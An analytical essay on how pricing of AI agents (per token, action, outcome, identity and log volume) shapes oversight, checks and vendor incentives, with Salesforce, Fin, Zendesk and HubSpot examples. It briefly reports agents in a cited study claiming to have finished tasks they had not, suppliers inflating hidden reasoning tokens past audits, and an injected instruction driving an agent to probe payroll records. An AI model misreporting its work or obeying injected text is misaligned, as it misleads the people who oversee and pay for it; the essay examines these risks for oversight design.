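A buyer who pays per token has to trust the supplier's count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this gives the supplier an incentive to overstate the count, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. "Morocco", for instance, could count as one token or three. The paper proposes charging per character instead, since a customer can count the characters in an answer. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test in which an auditor examines one answer after another until the evidence is strong enough to show misreporting.

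Charging per character doesn't help when the buyer never sees the text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and suppliers often charge for all of it but show only a summary. In one of Yang and Shi's test runs, reasoning made up 82% of the tokens that a Gemini model wrote. Yang and Shi also compared their records with the suppliers' bills, and the two differed by no more than about 1%. The bills therefore matched the reported counts, but the comparison couldn't show whether those counts were right.

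*Token Inflation* (2026) finds that a dishonest supplier could defeat two proposed audits of hidden reasoning, both of which rely on evidence the supplier controls. In one, the supplier could reuse or invent plausible blocks of reasoning and inflate the token count by an average of 1,469% without detection. The other predicts how long the reasoning should be, and the supplier could manipulate that prediction by rewriting answers or supplying misleading training data. Researchers have also begun to audit suppliers from outside, as in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026).

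An incentive to overcharge is not evidence that a particular supplier does so, and a supplier with competitors would risk losing customers by overcharging. A buyer can limit the damage by comparing the average cost of many finished jobs across suppliers, because padded token counts make a job more expensive at any price per token.

Hidden reasoning also makes agents harder to monitor. If the matching agent approves a false invoice, an investigator would want to read the reasoning behind the approval. The department has paid for that text by the token but may have only a summary of it.

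## Charging per action and for access by outside agents

A firm that pays per action saves money when its agents take fewer steps, including fewer checks. Some vendors now plan to charge similarly for each call that other companies' agents make into the vendor's system. The evidence comes from vendors' terms and reports about them, which show what behavior the prices encourage, but nobody seems to have measured how customers changed their agents in response.

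### From conversations to actions

When Salesforce launched Agentforce in late 2024, it charged $2 per conversation, however many actions the agent took. Some organizations balked at this, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce Announces Flex Credit Pricing*. In May 2025, Salesforce added a price of 20 credits, or $0.10, per action (Salesforce, 2025), and it still charges this.

The two prices are equal at 20 actions. Salesforce's own examples use one to five actions, so most simple jobs became much cheaper. Telling a customer where an order is takes two actions, one to identify the customer and one to retrieve the order. Booking a repair visit takes five, including two searches for appointment times, so a repeated lookup costs as much as the first.

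Suppose a supplier asks the finance department's supplier agent to change its bank details.

| Step | Conversation price | Action price |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the supplier | Included | $0.10 |
| Read the current bank details | Included | $0.10 |
| Look for other recent changes to the account | Included | $0.10 |
| Check that a clerk has confirmed the change by phone | Included | $0.10 |
| Update the bank details | Included | $0.10 |
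| Read the record again to make sure the change was saved | Included | $0.10 |
| Total | $2.00 | $0.60 |

Three of the six steps are checks. Dropping them halves the bill under per-action pricing but saves nothing under per-conversation pricing. The last check is useful because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

Pricing per conversation also has a drawback, because resuming a task after the conversation has ended incurs a second charge. *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model* (2026), a practitioner's guide, explains that a web conversation with a logged-in customer ends 24 hours after it starts. If the agent asks the supplier to confirm something and the answer arrives two days later, the department pays another $2.

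Customers can't pay by credit and by conversation in the same Salesforce installation. According to the guide, by November 2026 Salesforce's pricing page listed a price only for credits, and customers had to ask for the conversation price.

### When ten cents matters

Checking a rare and risky step costs very little. If 40 suppliers a month change their bank details, all three checks cost $12 a month. The check for the clerk's confirmation would pay for itself if it stopped one misdirected payment of $200,000 in every two million requests.

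The incentive is stronger for routine work. One extra identity check on each of 2,000 supplier emails costs $200 a month, and a manager trying to cut the bill could reasonably ask whether every email needs it. If the department built its own agent and each check added 2,000 uncached input tokens, a check would cost less than 2 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 10 cents under per-action pricing.

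Salesforce also charges customers for testing agents in a sandbox, a copy of the system, at 16 credits per action. Running a redesigned agent through 1,000 test requests with six actions each would cost $480. That is a small expense for one round of testing, but it could discourage a team from repeating the whole round after every small change.

For agents that serve employees, a firm can pay a flat fee per user instead of paying for each action. Salesforce sells add-ons from $125 per user per month that include unmetered use of such agents, and a $5 licence under which the firm pays for each action. The $125 add-on is cheaper for any user whose agents take more than 1,200 actions a month, and further checks add no charge under it. It wouldn't cover the supplier agent, which answers people outside the firm.

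### Fewer and broader actions

The other way to save money is to put more work into each action. According to Salesforce's help pages, quoted in *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model*, each action counts once "irrespective of the number of tokens processed", so an action that reads a long contract costs the same as one that reads a date.

Earlier accounts describe a limit on the number of tokens covered by the charge for one action. AgencyQ's *Agentforce Flex Credits* puts it at 10,000, and Chargebee, which sells billing software, calculated that an action using 20,001 tokens would cost 60 credits instead of 20. Salesforce appears to have dropped the limit, although the word "Currently" in its help pages suggests that this could change. Without a limit, customers have more reason to combine several actions into one.

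Customers can combine several steps into one billable action by building a custom action around a Flow, Salesforce's automation tool. The custom action costs 20 credits, the same as a standard one. If a routine payment query takes four lookups, combining them saves 30 cents per query, or $600 a month for 2,000 queries. *Salesforce Agentforce Credits & Cost Model* advises customers to cut actions they don't need, because an agent that takes four actions where two would do costs twice as much.

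Broader actions are harder to restrict. Suppose a developer builds an action called "Handle supplier request", which finds the supplier, returns payment dates and updates bank details if asked. An agent that only needs to answer questions about payment dates could then also edit bank details. With separate actions, the department could grant the lookup and withhold the edit.

They also make the log less informative. An entry for "Handle supplier request" shows that the agent did something for a supplier on Tuesday at 10:14, but it might not show whether the agent changed the bank account or whether it looked for the clerk's confirmation first. The developer could make the action write its own detailed log, but someone would have to think of doing this before the fraud happened.

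But some broad actions are safer than the narrow ones they replace. A developer could combine the update with the search for the clerk's confirmation, so that the action makes the change only if a clerk has confirmed it. The agent then can't skip the check, and the check adds nothing to the bill. This would help with agents that rarely make optional checks, like one of the teams in Yang and Shi's tests.

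Charging per action equally rewards combining a change with the checks it requires and combining it with unrelated lookups. The first makes an agent safer, while the second gives it permissions it doesn't need.

Charging per action gives firms little reason to merge agents. Salesforce does not charge when one subagent passes a conversation to another, unlike AWS, which charged Prime Video for every transition. The department could split the supplier agent into one that answers questions and one that changes bank details, and it would pay more only if the second agent repeated the first one's lookups. Salesforce also doesn't count handing a conversation to a person as an action, so the pricing doesn't discourage firms from letting agents refer conversations to staff.

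### Other definitions of an action

Vendors disagree about how much work one action covers. Workato, which sells automation software, counts an agent's response as one action, including the skills that the agent calls directly, so an extra lookup in the same response would usually be free. But Workato charges separately for a shared function that a skill calls, so a developer who puts a common check in a shared function may pay more than one who copies it into every skill. Copies are harder to maintain, because a developer who finds a mistake in the check has to correct it in every skill.

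Temporal runs long, multi-step programs for other companies. It bills several updates to a program's search labels as one action if the program sends them in a single command. This makes batching cheaper, which is probably harmless here because search labels only help people find a program.

### What the bill records

Charging per action gives the vendor a reason to itemise usage. Salesforce's free Digital Wallet breaks down credit use by agent and by action, and customers can add their own tags for departments or cost centres. Salesforce says it provides more detailed usage data for credits than for conversations.

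A bill that counts each type of action could help a financial controller notice a problem without reading transcripts. If a supplier agent normally changes bank details 40 times a month and the bill shows 300 changes, something has probably gone wrong. The increase would be harder to notice if the bill counted those changes among 2,000 uses of a broad action such as "Handle supplier request".

A bill is still a poor substitute for an audit log, because it wouldn't show which accounts the agent changed or why. Hand-offs between subagents are free, so the bill may not list them, and an investigator would need them to trace a request from one subagent to the next.

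Charging per action also does not stop an agent that is running out of control. Salesforce lets customers set alerts, for instance when they have used 80% of their credits, but a request on its customer forum for a hard limit was still open in October 2026.

### Salesforce's plan for outside agents

Firms can use outside agents instead of a vendor's own. For example, a sales team can connect Claude to its Salesforce data through an API (a software interface) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Much of the work then happens outside Salesforce, which earns nothing from the tokens Claude uses.

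Salesforce plans to register outside agents and charge for their calls. Digital Matters' *Salesforce Agent Registration* (2026) quotes the terms from a help article Salesforce published on September 17. Administrators will register each agent, giving it its own identity instead of that of the person it assists. Every successful call will then count as a "Headless Platform Interaction" and use credits.

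Salesforce was aiming for November, but by the middle of that month Digital Matters had seen no announcement that registration was available. Salesforce's August 31 rate card lists the rate as "TBA", and the company promises 30 days' notice before it starts charging.

The deadline to register depends on the customer.

| Customer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Bought Salesforce on or after September 17, 2026, and connects agents through its APIs | Three months after Salesforce says registration is available |
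| Existing customer that connects agents through Salesforce's APIs | When the contract comes up for renewal |
| Any customer that uses a Salesforce MCP server | Three months after Salesforce says registration is available |

Salesforce changed the billing unit while it was still preparing the plan. Its August 18 card referred to creating, reading, updating and deleting records. Redress Compliance describes two meters without prices, one for those operations and one for running Flows and custom code. Two weeks after the card, Salesforce listed the single interaction unit. The two meters would have let Salesforce charge more for a Flow that does ten things than for reading one record. If all calls cost the same, customers have more reason to use the Flow.

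The new charge will come on top of others. According to Redress Compliance, an outside agent already uses credits when it runs an Agentforce action through MCP, and the account behind each call needs a valid Salesforce licence. A firm could therefore pay Salesforce for the licence, the action and the interaction, and pay an AI company for the tokens.

The Information's *How Salesforce's Claude 'Tax' Backfired With Customers* reports that some customers' representatives asked why they should pay both Anthropic and Salesforce. The plan is especially awkward because the two companies are partners. In August, Salesforce (2026) announced a plugin with 37 ready-made sales skills that lets people work with Salesforce data inside Claude. LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) had already warned in September that Salesforce's growing number of pricing models could cause friction with customers who use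 AI from several suppliers.

Salesforce may since have narrowed the charge. On December 3, LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported that Salesforce now distinguishes business users' agents from more autonomous enterprise agents, which will use credits when they connect through its MCP server. If business users' agents are exempt, a salesperson who asks Claude to update a contact might pay nothing extra, while a company whose agent updates contacts all night would pay for each call. The reports don't establish whether customers' complaints led to this change.

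Other vendors are also moving toward charging for access by outside agents. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* describes Salesforce as leading the software industry's attempt to collect such fees. Workday, which sells human resources and finance software, has customers register outside agents through an API, and its instructions refer them to a page on how agents affect their Workday credits.

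### How customers might respond

Customers have at least four ways to reduce what they would pay under a per-call charge. Salesforce's terms and current practice show that each is possible, but there is no price yet, so it is an inference that customers would use them to save money.

| Response | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Make fewer, larger calls | Salesforce points developers to Flows for multi-step work | Firms would combine calls to save fees |
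| Send many agents' requests through one gateway agent | Each account that makes calls needs a licence | Firms would use one account for several agents |
| Read the data somewhere else | Salesforce sells data sharing by the million rows | Firms would use it to avoid charges per call |
| Sign the agent in as a person | Many teams do this today | Some would keep doing it to avoid the fee |

Customers seem most likely to respond by making larger calls, since they have other reasons to do so. ClonePartner, a software vendor, says that each tool in Salesforce's catalogue of interfaces performs a single kind of request, so developers need a Flow for anything longer. According to Redress Compliance, operations on records through MCP also count towards a customer's daily limit on API requests. A firm near that limit would want fewer calls even if they were free. Larger calls would affect oversight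 in the same way as broad actions.

A gateway reduces the firm's call charges only if it combines requests or reuses earlier answers. If twelve agents make 100 calls each and the gateway passes them all on, Salesforce still counts 1,200 calls. The firm could save more on licences, assuming that registered agents still need them, and it would have one agent to register instead of twelve. But the gateway would have the same weaknesses as a shared account, with one name in Salesforce's logs and the permissions of all twelve agents.

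Reading data outside Salesforce could be very cheap. Salesforce charges 60 credits, or 30 cents, to share a million rows with an outside system. If a call by an outside agent cost 20 credits, the same as an Agentforce action, sharing a million rows would cost as much as three calls. Agents would then read the data under the outside system's permissions, and Salesforce would have no record of which agent looked at which customer. If the firm made its own copy, the data could also be out of date. A payment agent working from last night's copy would miss a block that a clerk had put on a suspicious account this morning. Agents would still have to call Salesforce to change a record.

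Firms wouldn't have to change anything to present an agent as a person. Digital Matters reports that many teams already connect an AI tool by signing in as an employee, which gives the tool that employee's access. Once registration carries a fee, leaving the agent under the employee's name would save money, although it would break the new terms after the deadline. A firm might also describe an agent as a traditional integration, a fixed connection between two programs that keeps its current pricing. The distinction could be hard to enforce if an old integration is updated with a language model that chooses some of its steps. SAP's dispute with Diageo over indirect use shows how expensive such disagreements can become.

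The distinction LeMagIT describes would give firms another reason to relabel agents. For example, a firm could have an employee formally start an autonomous agent each morning and call it that employee's assistant.

### Registration as oversight and as a toll

Registration would keep outside agents from getting more access than they need. In guidance on outside agents, Salesforce gives the example of Claude reading accounts, contacts and case histories. If an administrator gives Claude the permissions of a customer service representative, it can also see the sales pipeline, billing data and internal notes, none of which it needs. If Claude had its own identity, administrators could limit it to those three kinds of records and trace or block it separately from the employee.

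But Salesforce has tied this improvement to a charge. According to Digital Matters, Salesforce says registration makes an agent's activity "visible, governable, and billable". Customers whose agents make thousands of calls under an employee's name most need to register them, and would also pay the most.

The deadlines suggest that billing matters to Salesforce at least as much as security. An agent that uses an employee's login is equally risky whether the contract ends next month or in two years, yet existing customers that connect through APIs can wait until renewal to register. Salesforce may have no choice, since it can't easily add charges to a signed contract, but it could have required registration now and started billing later. It is stricter about MCP, giving every customer the same three months to register.

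The rate mainly determines whether the fee works as a toll on competitors. Agentforce customers pay 20 credits (10 cents) per action, including tokens. If outside agents were charged the same rate per call, one that made five calls to answer a supplier would cost 50 cents, as would an Agentforce agent that took five actions. But the firm would also have to pay for the outside agent's tokens, so equal rates would still favour Salesforce's own agents. A much lower rate, such as one credit (half a cent) per call, would be easier to justify as the cost of running the system.

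The billing record would also omit refused calls, which security staff most need to see, because Salesforce plans to count only successful ones. If an injected instruction made the supplier agent try to open payroll records 200 times and Salesforce refused each request, the bill would not show the attempts. The firm would need a separate log of refused calls, or an alert based on them.

The fee does give Salesforce a financial reason to look for hidden agents. Salesforce could search its records for employee accounts that a person probably isn't operating, such as one that makes 500 calls an hour at three in the morning. A customer might resent the resulting invoice but might also learn about an agent that its security team didn't know it had. Salesforce could get customers to register more of these agents voluntarily by separating registration from billing, as Microsoft does.

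## Charging per outcome

Under outcome pricing, the vendor pays to run the agents and earns nothing when they fail. The vendor, rather than the customer, therefore decides how many agents to use, which models to run and what to check. Customer service vendors publish detailed rules for what they count as success, so their terms are easy to compare. The evidence on how these rules work in practice is much weaker. There is only economic theory and a few customer complaints, and there seem to be no independent tests.

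### What counts as a resolution

Most of these vendors charge for a resolution, which roughly means that the agent answered and the customer didn't then ask for a person. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives the rules for Fin, the agent Intercom has renamed itself after. Zendesk gives another version, and so does HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* quotes a definition for Salesforce's Help Agent from Prasad Raje, a Salesforce product executive.

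| Vendor | List price | When silence counts as success | What prevents the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | The customer leaves after an answer | A request for more help, even much later in the same conversation |
| Zendesk | Not published | 72 hours pass and a language model judges the request resolved | A handoff to a person, or a failed check |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours pass after the agent has shared a source or performed an action | The customer asks for a person, or triggers a handoff rule, within 72 hours |
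| Salesforce | $2.00 | The session passes two hours (ten minutes by phone) with at least two turns of messages | Negative final feedback, or a handoff without positive feedback |

All four vendors can charge for a customer who stops replying. In its launch announcement, Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under the formal definition the customer has to express that unhappiness to prevent the charge. Raje told Martin that if someone closes the tab, Salesforce can't see why.

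The vendors also treat returning customers differently. Fin cancels the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. HubSpot treats the result as final after 72 hours, even if the customer complains later. Under an earlier version of its rules, HubSpot didn't charge after any handoff to a person within 72 hours. By August 2026, only handoffs triggered by the customer prevented the charge, so a clerk who noticed a bad answer and took over no longer prevented it.

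Zendesk has the strictest test of the four. It has divided conversations into tiers since May 18, 2026, and conversations that fail the language model's check don't use up the buyer's allowance. Buyers have to ask for the current price. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar test, in which the agent must give a complete answer and a language model must judge the conversation resolved. Atlassian planned to start charging on December 3, 2026, according to its *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions*.

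These definitions and prices may change again soon. Until April 2026, HubSpot charged $1 per conversation, resolved or not. In June, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026), so one company may soon use two of the four definitions and charge twice as much under one as under the other.

### When the outcome price is cheaper

A Salesforce customer can compare the outcome price with the action price directly, because both use the same credits. On Salesforce's August 2026 rate card, a resolution costs 400 credits and a standard action costs 20. If an average case takes n actions, including cases that the agent fails to resolve, it costs 20n credits under action pricing. If the agent resolves a share q of cases, the average case costs 400q credits under outcome pricing. The outcome price is therefore cheaper when:

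n > 20q

At a 60% resolution rate, action pricing and outcome pricing cost the same when a case takes 12 actions. The break-even rises to 14 actions at 70%, the rate that Salesforce reports for its own help site. The examples on Salesforce's price page use one to five actions, so action pricing would be much cheaper for those jobs. For 2,000 supplier emails a month at three actions each, the finance department would pay a total of $600 under action pricing, or $2,400 under outcome pricing with a 60% resolution rate. At 15 actions each, action pricing would cost $3,000.

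Paying per outcome is cheaper for buyers whose cases take many actions or often fail. If each case takes five actions, the outcome price is cheaper only when the agent resolves fewer than a quarter of cases, and vendors presumably don't want customers with resolution rates that low. On phone calls, the outcome price becomes cheaper after fewer actions, because each voice action costs 30 credits. At a 60% resolution rate, it is cheaper for calls that take more than eight actions.

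The comparison leaves out some savings from outcome pricing. The $2 fee also covers the agent's use of Data 360, Salesforce's customer data service, which customers otherwise pay for separately. Test resolutions in a sandbox are free, so the $480 round of testing in the earlier example would cost nothing. But Mansfield, a consultant who helps firms negotiate with Salesforce, reports a minimum purchase of 1,000 resolutions, or $2,000 at the list price.

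### Decisions that move to the vendor

If a vendor charges p per resolution, resolves a share q of cases and spends c on the average case, it earns pq − c per case. At Fin's price, with 60% of cases resolved and an assumed running cost of 30 cents, it earns about 29 cents. Merging two of the agents behind the service might cut the cost to 20 cents and the resolution rate to 55%. The vendor's profit would rise to about 34 cents per case, but one customer in twenty would no longer get a working answer. The same calculation could instead favour splitting one agent into two. In either case, the buyer would probably see only a slightly lower resolution rate, which could have many causes.

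Outcome pricing also makes checks a cost to the vendor. The supplier agent's three checks on a change of bank details added 30 cents to the buyer's bill under action pricing but add nothing under outcome pricing, so the buyer has good reason to want them. But at Fin's price, the vendor would lose money on a five-cent check unless the check raised the resolution rate by at least five percentage points. A check that stops the agent from showing one supplier another supplier's invoices might prevent serious harm without raising that rate.

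The vendor also chooses the models. *Teaming Up with AI* and *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, both from 2026, treat this as moral hazard, the economists' term for a hidden choice that benefits the person making it at someone else's expense. *Teaming Up with AI* describes a provider that prefers a cheap model while the user prefers a better one. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* shows that when the provider's pay depends on the result, its best choice of model changes at a threshold. If a stronger model costs 20 cents more per case and resolves ten more cases in a hundred, it increases the vendor's profit only when the fee per resolution is above $2. A buyer who negotiates a very low fee may therefore get a weaker model.

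Fin changed its main model without changing its price. According to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*, the company moved almost all its English chat and email conversations from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 to its own model, Apex, a week before announcing it. VentureBeat reported that Apex cost about a fifth as much to run as leading general models and that existing customers got it under the same outcome pricing.

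The change may well have been good for customers. Fin reports that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. The change also benefited Fin by raising its success rate and lowering its cost. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*, the 99-cent price lost money at first and became profitable for these two reasons.

Fin lists nine models behind what looks to the buyer like a single agent. Most do one fixed step, such as finding documents or detecting the customer's language, so the nine models aren't nine agents. One model decides when to hand a conversation to a person, and another classifies the customer's reply as positive, negative or neither. Both affect whether Fin gets paid. Fin's own figure for the handoff model's accuracy is over 98%.

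### Paying for only part of the job

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, stronger rewards for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest. A customer service vendor paid for closing conversations may therefore put less effort into unmeasured tasks such as protecting privacy, getting hard cases right and handing over to a person at the right time.

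A simplified version of their model has two kinds of effort, m for the measured task and u for the unmeasured ones. The vendor earns p for each unit of m, and gains v from each unit of u, perhaps through its reputation. Its cost is ½(m² + u²) + kmu, where k shows how far effort on one task makes the other more expensive. As long as both efforts are positive, the vendor's best choice is:

u = (v − kp)/(1 − k²)

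With v = 1 and k = 0.5, raising the reward for resolutions, p, from 1 to 1.5 cuts the vendor's unmeasured effort, u, from 0.67 to 0.33, and u falls to zero when p reaches 2. If k is zero, the two tasks don't compete and the reward has no effect on u. If k is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, so a higher reward increases u.

Nobody seems to have measured k for customer service agents, and it probably differs between tasks. Better models can help with both kinds of work. Fin reports that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than its predecessor and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (made-up statements). Identity checks, by contrast, cost money and may make an honest customer give up.

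The stolen payment shows how far the measured result can be from the one the firm wants. If the fraudster asks the agent to change the bank details and replies "thanks" once it has, Fin would record a confirmed resolution. HubSpot and Salesforce would also charge, and Zendesk's language model would be assessing a polite conversation in which the agent did what the customer asked. If the agent refused and the fraudster demanded a person, none of the four would normally charge.

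The pricing of unanswered questions creates a similar problem for privacy. Fin doesn't charge if it asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, which protects the buyer from paying for an unfinished conversation. If Fin treats a request for proof of identity the same way, the vendor earns nothing when the agent asks for proof and the customer leaves, but earns 99 cents when the agent answers immediately. The vendor also has a reason to ask for broad permissions, because an agent that can edit bank details will resolve more requests than one that can only pass them to a clerk.

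In hard cases, the agent may give a plausible but wrong answer. If it tells a supplier that its payment will arrive on Friday, the supplier will probably leave satisfied, whether or not the date is right. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* makes the general point that pay-per-resolution doesn't test accuracy by default, which matters particularly in regulated industries.

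Intercom's pricing for Fin partly addresses the incentive to avoid handoffs. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a handoff to a person. Intercom said this would let customers include a person where compliance requires it. The finance department could use such a procedure to send every change of bank details to a clerk, and Intercom would earn as much as if Fin had made the change itself. Intercom still earns nothing when Fin hands off a conversation on its own initiative because a customer seems frustrated.

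Pricing for sales agents creates a different incentive problem. Fin's vendor charges $9.99 when the agent classifies a prospect as meeting the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it doesn't. The vendor therefore earns about ten times as much when Fin accepts a doubtful prospect as when it rejects one.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also supports putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in different jobs. The department could pay per resolution for answers about payment dates and leave changes to bank details to a clerk, or to an agent it pays for by the token. This split would also suit separation of duties.

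Another remedy is to weaken the vendor's reward for resolving cases without a person. Salesforce will sell unlimited resolutions for a fee per login or per member, according to *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*. Under those plans, the vendor doesn't lose money when it hands a case to a person. But *Teaming Up with AI* warns that a flat subscription can lead a provider to accept lower quality to save money.

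### Disputed resolutions

The best evidence of wrong charges comes from *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, on a Zendesk customer forum. A customer there checked 100 real tickets and found that the software had not actually resolved about 30 of them. The customer thought staff might take more than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons, by which time Zendesk would already have counted the ticket as resolved. If a buyer pays for every counted resolution and 30% are wrong, each real one costs about 43% more.

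In a copy of the same thread, others complained in May 2024 that Zendesk counted conversations as resolved when the customer had just left. These few accounts concern an older definition, and customers with accurate bills had little reason to post. Zendesk's current rules address part of the complaint, because the language model can decline to count a conversation in which the customer stopped replying. No published test seems to show how accurately it does this.

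Reopened cases would be a better measure. HubSpot could count how many customers wrote again about the same problem within 30 days of a resolution, which its 72-hour rule does not measure. Intercom's reports separate confirmed resolutions from assumed ones, so a buyer could also ask a random sample of the customers who left silently whether they got what they needed.

### Do vendors have reason to check their own work?

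A vendor that earns money only for success has a reason to find out why its agents fail. It pays when an agent repeats a failed step, whereas a per-token vendor earns more. Outcome vendors also compete on resolution rates and have reputations to protect. Sequence, which sells billing software, reports that Intercom offers a 90-day money-back guarantee and a payment of up to $1 million if Fin misses agreed targets. If those targets are resolution rates, though, the guarantee adds to the pressure to do well on the measured task.

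Refunds alone don't remove the incentive to give doubtful answers. Intercom earns nothing when its agent, Fin, hands over a case it can't solve, and nothing when Fin gives a wrong answer and the customer comes back. But if the customer gives up after a wrong answer, Intercom keeps the 99 cents. So apart from running costs and harm to its reputation, Intercom never does worse by having Fin try to answer than by having it hand the case over.

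An audit with fines could change this. If the buyer checks a random share a of the resolutions it paid for, a false claim loses the vendor money on average only if the vendor must pay a fine of more than p(1 − a)/a in addition to the refund, where p is the price per resolution. For a department that checks 100 of 1,200 Salesforce resolutions a month, the fine would have to exceed $22 per false claim found. At five minutes per conversation and $100 an hour, the checks would cost about $833, over a third of the $2,400 bill. Checking fewer conversations would cost less but require a larger fine.

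*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) simulates outcome pricing with audits and fines. The provider receives 20% of the value of each verified fix, and weekly output is limited by the agents' computing budget or employees' review time, whichever runs out first. For a finance department, review time could easily be the tighter limit. If the vendor does the reviewing, the department has less work, but the check is no longer independent.

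*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that inspecting which model a provider used eliminates the moral hazard in that choice, if the buyer can afford the inspection. Some providers would gain too, because a buyer might pay for an expensive model only if it could verify that it was getting one. This supports a right to inspect, though a buyer who knew the model still wouldn't know whether the agent had checked anyone's identity.

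Reputation helps only if buyers notice when the service gets worse. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) points out that a user who gets a poor result can't tell bad luck from deliberate degradation. *Teaming Up with AI* adds that evaluation is often noisy and expensive and may itself rely on AI. Large buyers with thousands of conversations can detect a small decline, but a firm with 50 a month probably can't.

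### Liability, logs and legal duties

The published definitions determine when the buyer owes a fee, but they don't cover losses the agent causes. If the supplier agent's "resolved" conversation leads to a misdirected $200,000 payment, cancelling the charge returns $2. Many software contracts also cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. For a department that pays $2,400 a month, the cap would be $28,800, about a seventh of the loss. Charging per outcome therefore moves the risk of paying for failed work to the vendor but leaves most of the risk of harm with the buyer and its suppliers.

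Mansfield advises buyers to put the definition of a resolution in the order form, along with terms for disputes, reports to verify the bill, and recourse if the reported resolution rate doesn't match their experience. Raje told Martin that in a dispute Salesforce can provide session counts and complete transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly. Those records would settle whether a conversation met the definition, but not whether the answer was right. Neither account mentions an independent party to decide disputes.

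Access to billing records has improved. In May, Zendesk (2026) added a table showing which tickets it had counted and when. Under its new system, Zendesk also shows which tier it gave each conversation and why. Fin lets buyers open the conversations that led to charges.

An investigator tracing the stolen payment would need records beyond the conversation, such as the documents the agent retrieved, the changes it made in the accounting system, and the model version that was running. Without the version, a Fin customer could not have tested whether an increase in errors began with the switch to Apex. A buyer can ask for these logs in the contract, along with advance notice of model changes and the right to review a random sample of conversations. The buyer should also keep its own record of changes to bank details, which it can consult without the vendor's cooperation.

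The buyer's legal duties don't seem to change with the billing unit. The EU's AI Act essentially defines a deployer as an organization that uses an AI system under its authority, and this doesn't depend on how the supplier charges. Deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would not normally include an agent that answers suppliers, must assign people to oversee the system and keep the logs that they control. When the vendor runs the whole service, the vendor may control many of the logs.

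A firm also cannot easily pass responsibility to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had relied on the answer and bought tickets, so a vendor that counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying could have charged for this one.

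## Paying for identities, logs and monitoring

Firms pay to watch their agents as well as to run them. Suppliers of oversight may charge by the account, machine, log entry or month of storage. The best evidence of what happens when logs cost extra comes from a US government review of a 2023 break-in to Microsoft email accounts. There is less evidence on agents, and it consists mainly of Microsoft's licensing terms.

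### What the suppliers count

A supplier that charges per identity bills for each account it issues or protects. The bill therefore rises when a firm splits one agent into several, unless the new agents share an account.

Under per-host pricing, the supplier charges for each physical or virtual machine it monitors. Splitting one agent into several raises the bill only if the new agents run on additional machines. Running every agent on one machine is cheapest, but an attacker who takes over one agent may then be able to reach the others' files and credentials.

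Many security teams send their logs to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which gathers records from many systems and raises alerts about unusual activity. Most of these platforms charge by the volume of logs they take in, according to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency. Some licences include a free allowance, and others cap the volume at an amount bought in advance. A customer with no cap can run up a very large bill, partly because some platforms' default settings increase the volume. A supplier can also charge per log entry, regardless of length. Splitting one agent into several raises either charge only if the new agents produce more records in total.

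Retention charges rise with how much a firm stores and for how long, so the firm has a reason to delete old records that it may later need. If a payment is stolen and the supplier first asks about it 45 days later, a log that goes back only 30 days won't cover the theft.

### Logging three agents or thirty

Suppose a finance department handles 50,000 cases a month, and each case takes 20 steps no matter how many agents share the work. Each step produces a 10-kilobyte log entry, which includes the text the agent read and wrote. Each hand-off between agents adds two entries, one when the message is sent and one when it is received.

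With three agents, the average case has one hand-off, so the department logs 1.1 million entries a month, or 11 gigabytes. With thirty agents and six hand-offs per case, it logs 1.6 million entries, or 16 gigabytes. In the table, the Microsoft prices are current list prices and the others are illustrative. A real supplier would apply only some of these charges.

| Charge | Price | 3 agents, per month | 30 agents, per month |
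|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | $5 each | $15 | $150 |
| Hosts, if all the agents share three machines | $15 each | $45 | $45 |
| Hosts, if each agent has its own machine | $15 each | $45 | $450 |
| Log entries | $2 per million | $2.20 | $3.20 |
| Log volume | $5 per gigabyte | $55 | $80 |
| Twelve months of storage | 10 cents per gigabyte per month | $13.20 | $19.20 |
| Microsoft agent identities | Free | $0 | $0 |
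| Agent 365, with one sponsor for all the agents | $15 per user | $15 | $15 |

Splitting the work multiplies the identity charge by ten but raises the log-volume charge by only 45%. The extra $25 a month for log volume would pay for 15 minutes of staff time at $100 an hour, so it is unlikely to make anyone merge agents. Running all thirty agents on separate machines would add $405 a month, which could be enough to make someone merge them.

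A charge per gigabyte affects how much each entry contains more than it affects the number of agents. If the department recorded only the time, the identity and the action, an entry might shrink to half a kilobyte. The volume charge for thirty agents would then fall from $80 to $4, while going back to three agents would cut it only to $55. But the shorter log would show that the supplier agent had changed a bank account and omit the email that prompted the change. A charge per entry has the opposite effect, because adding detail to an entry is free but recording another step adds to the bill.

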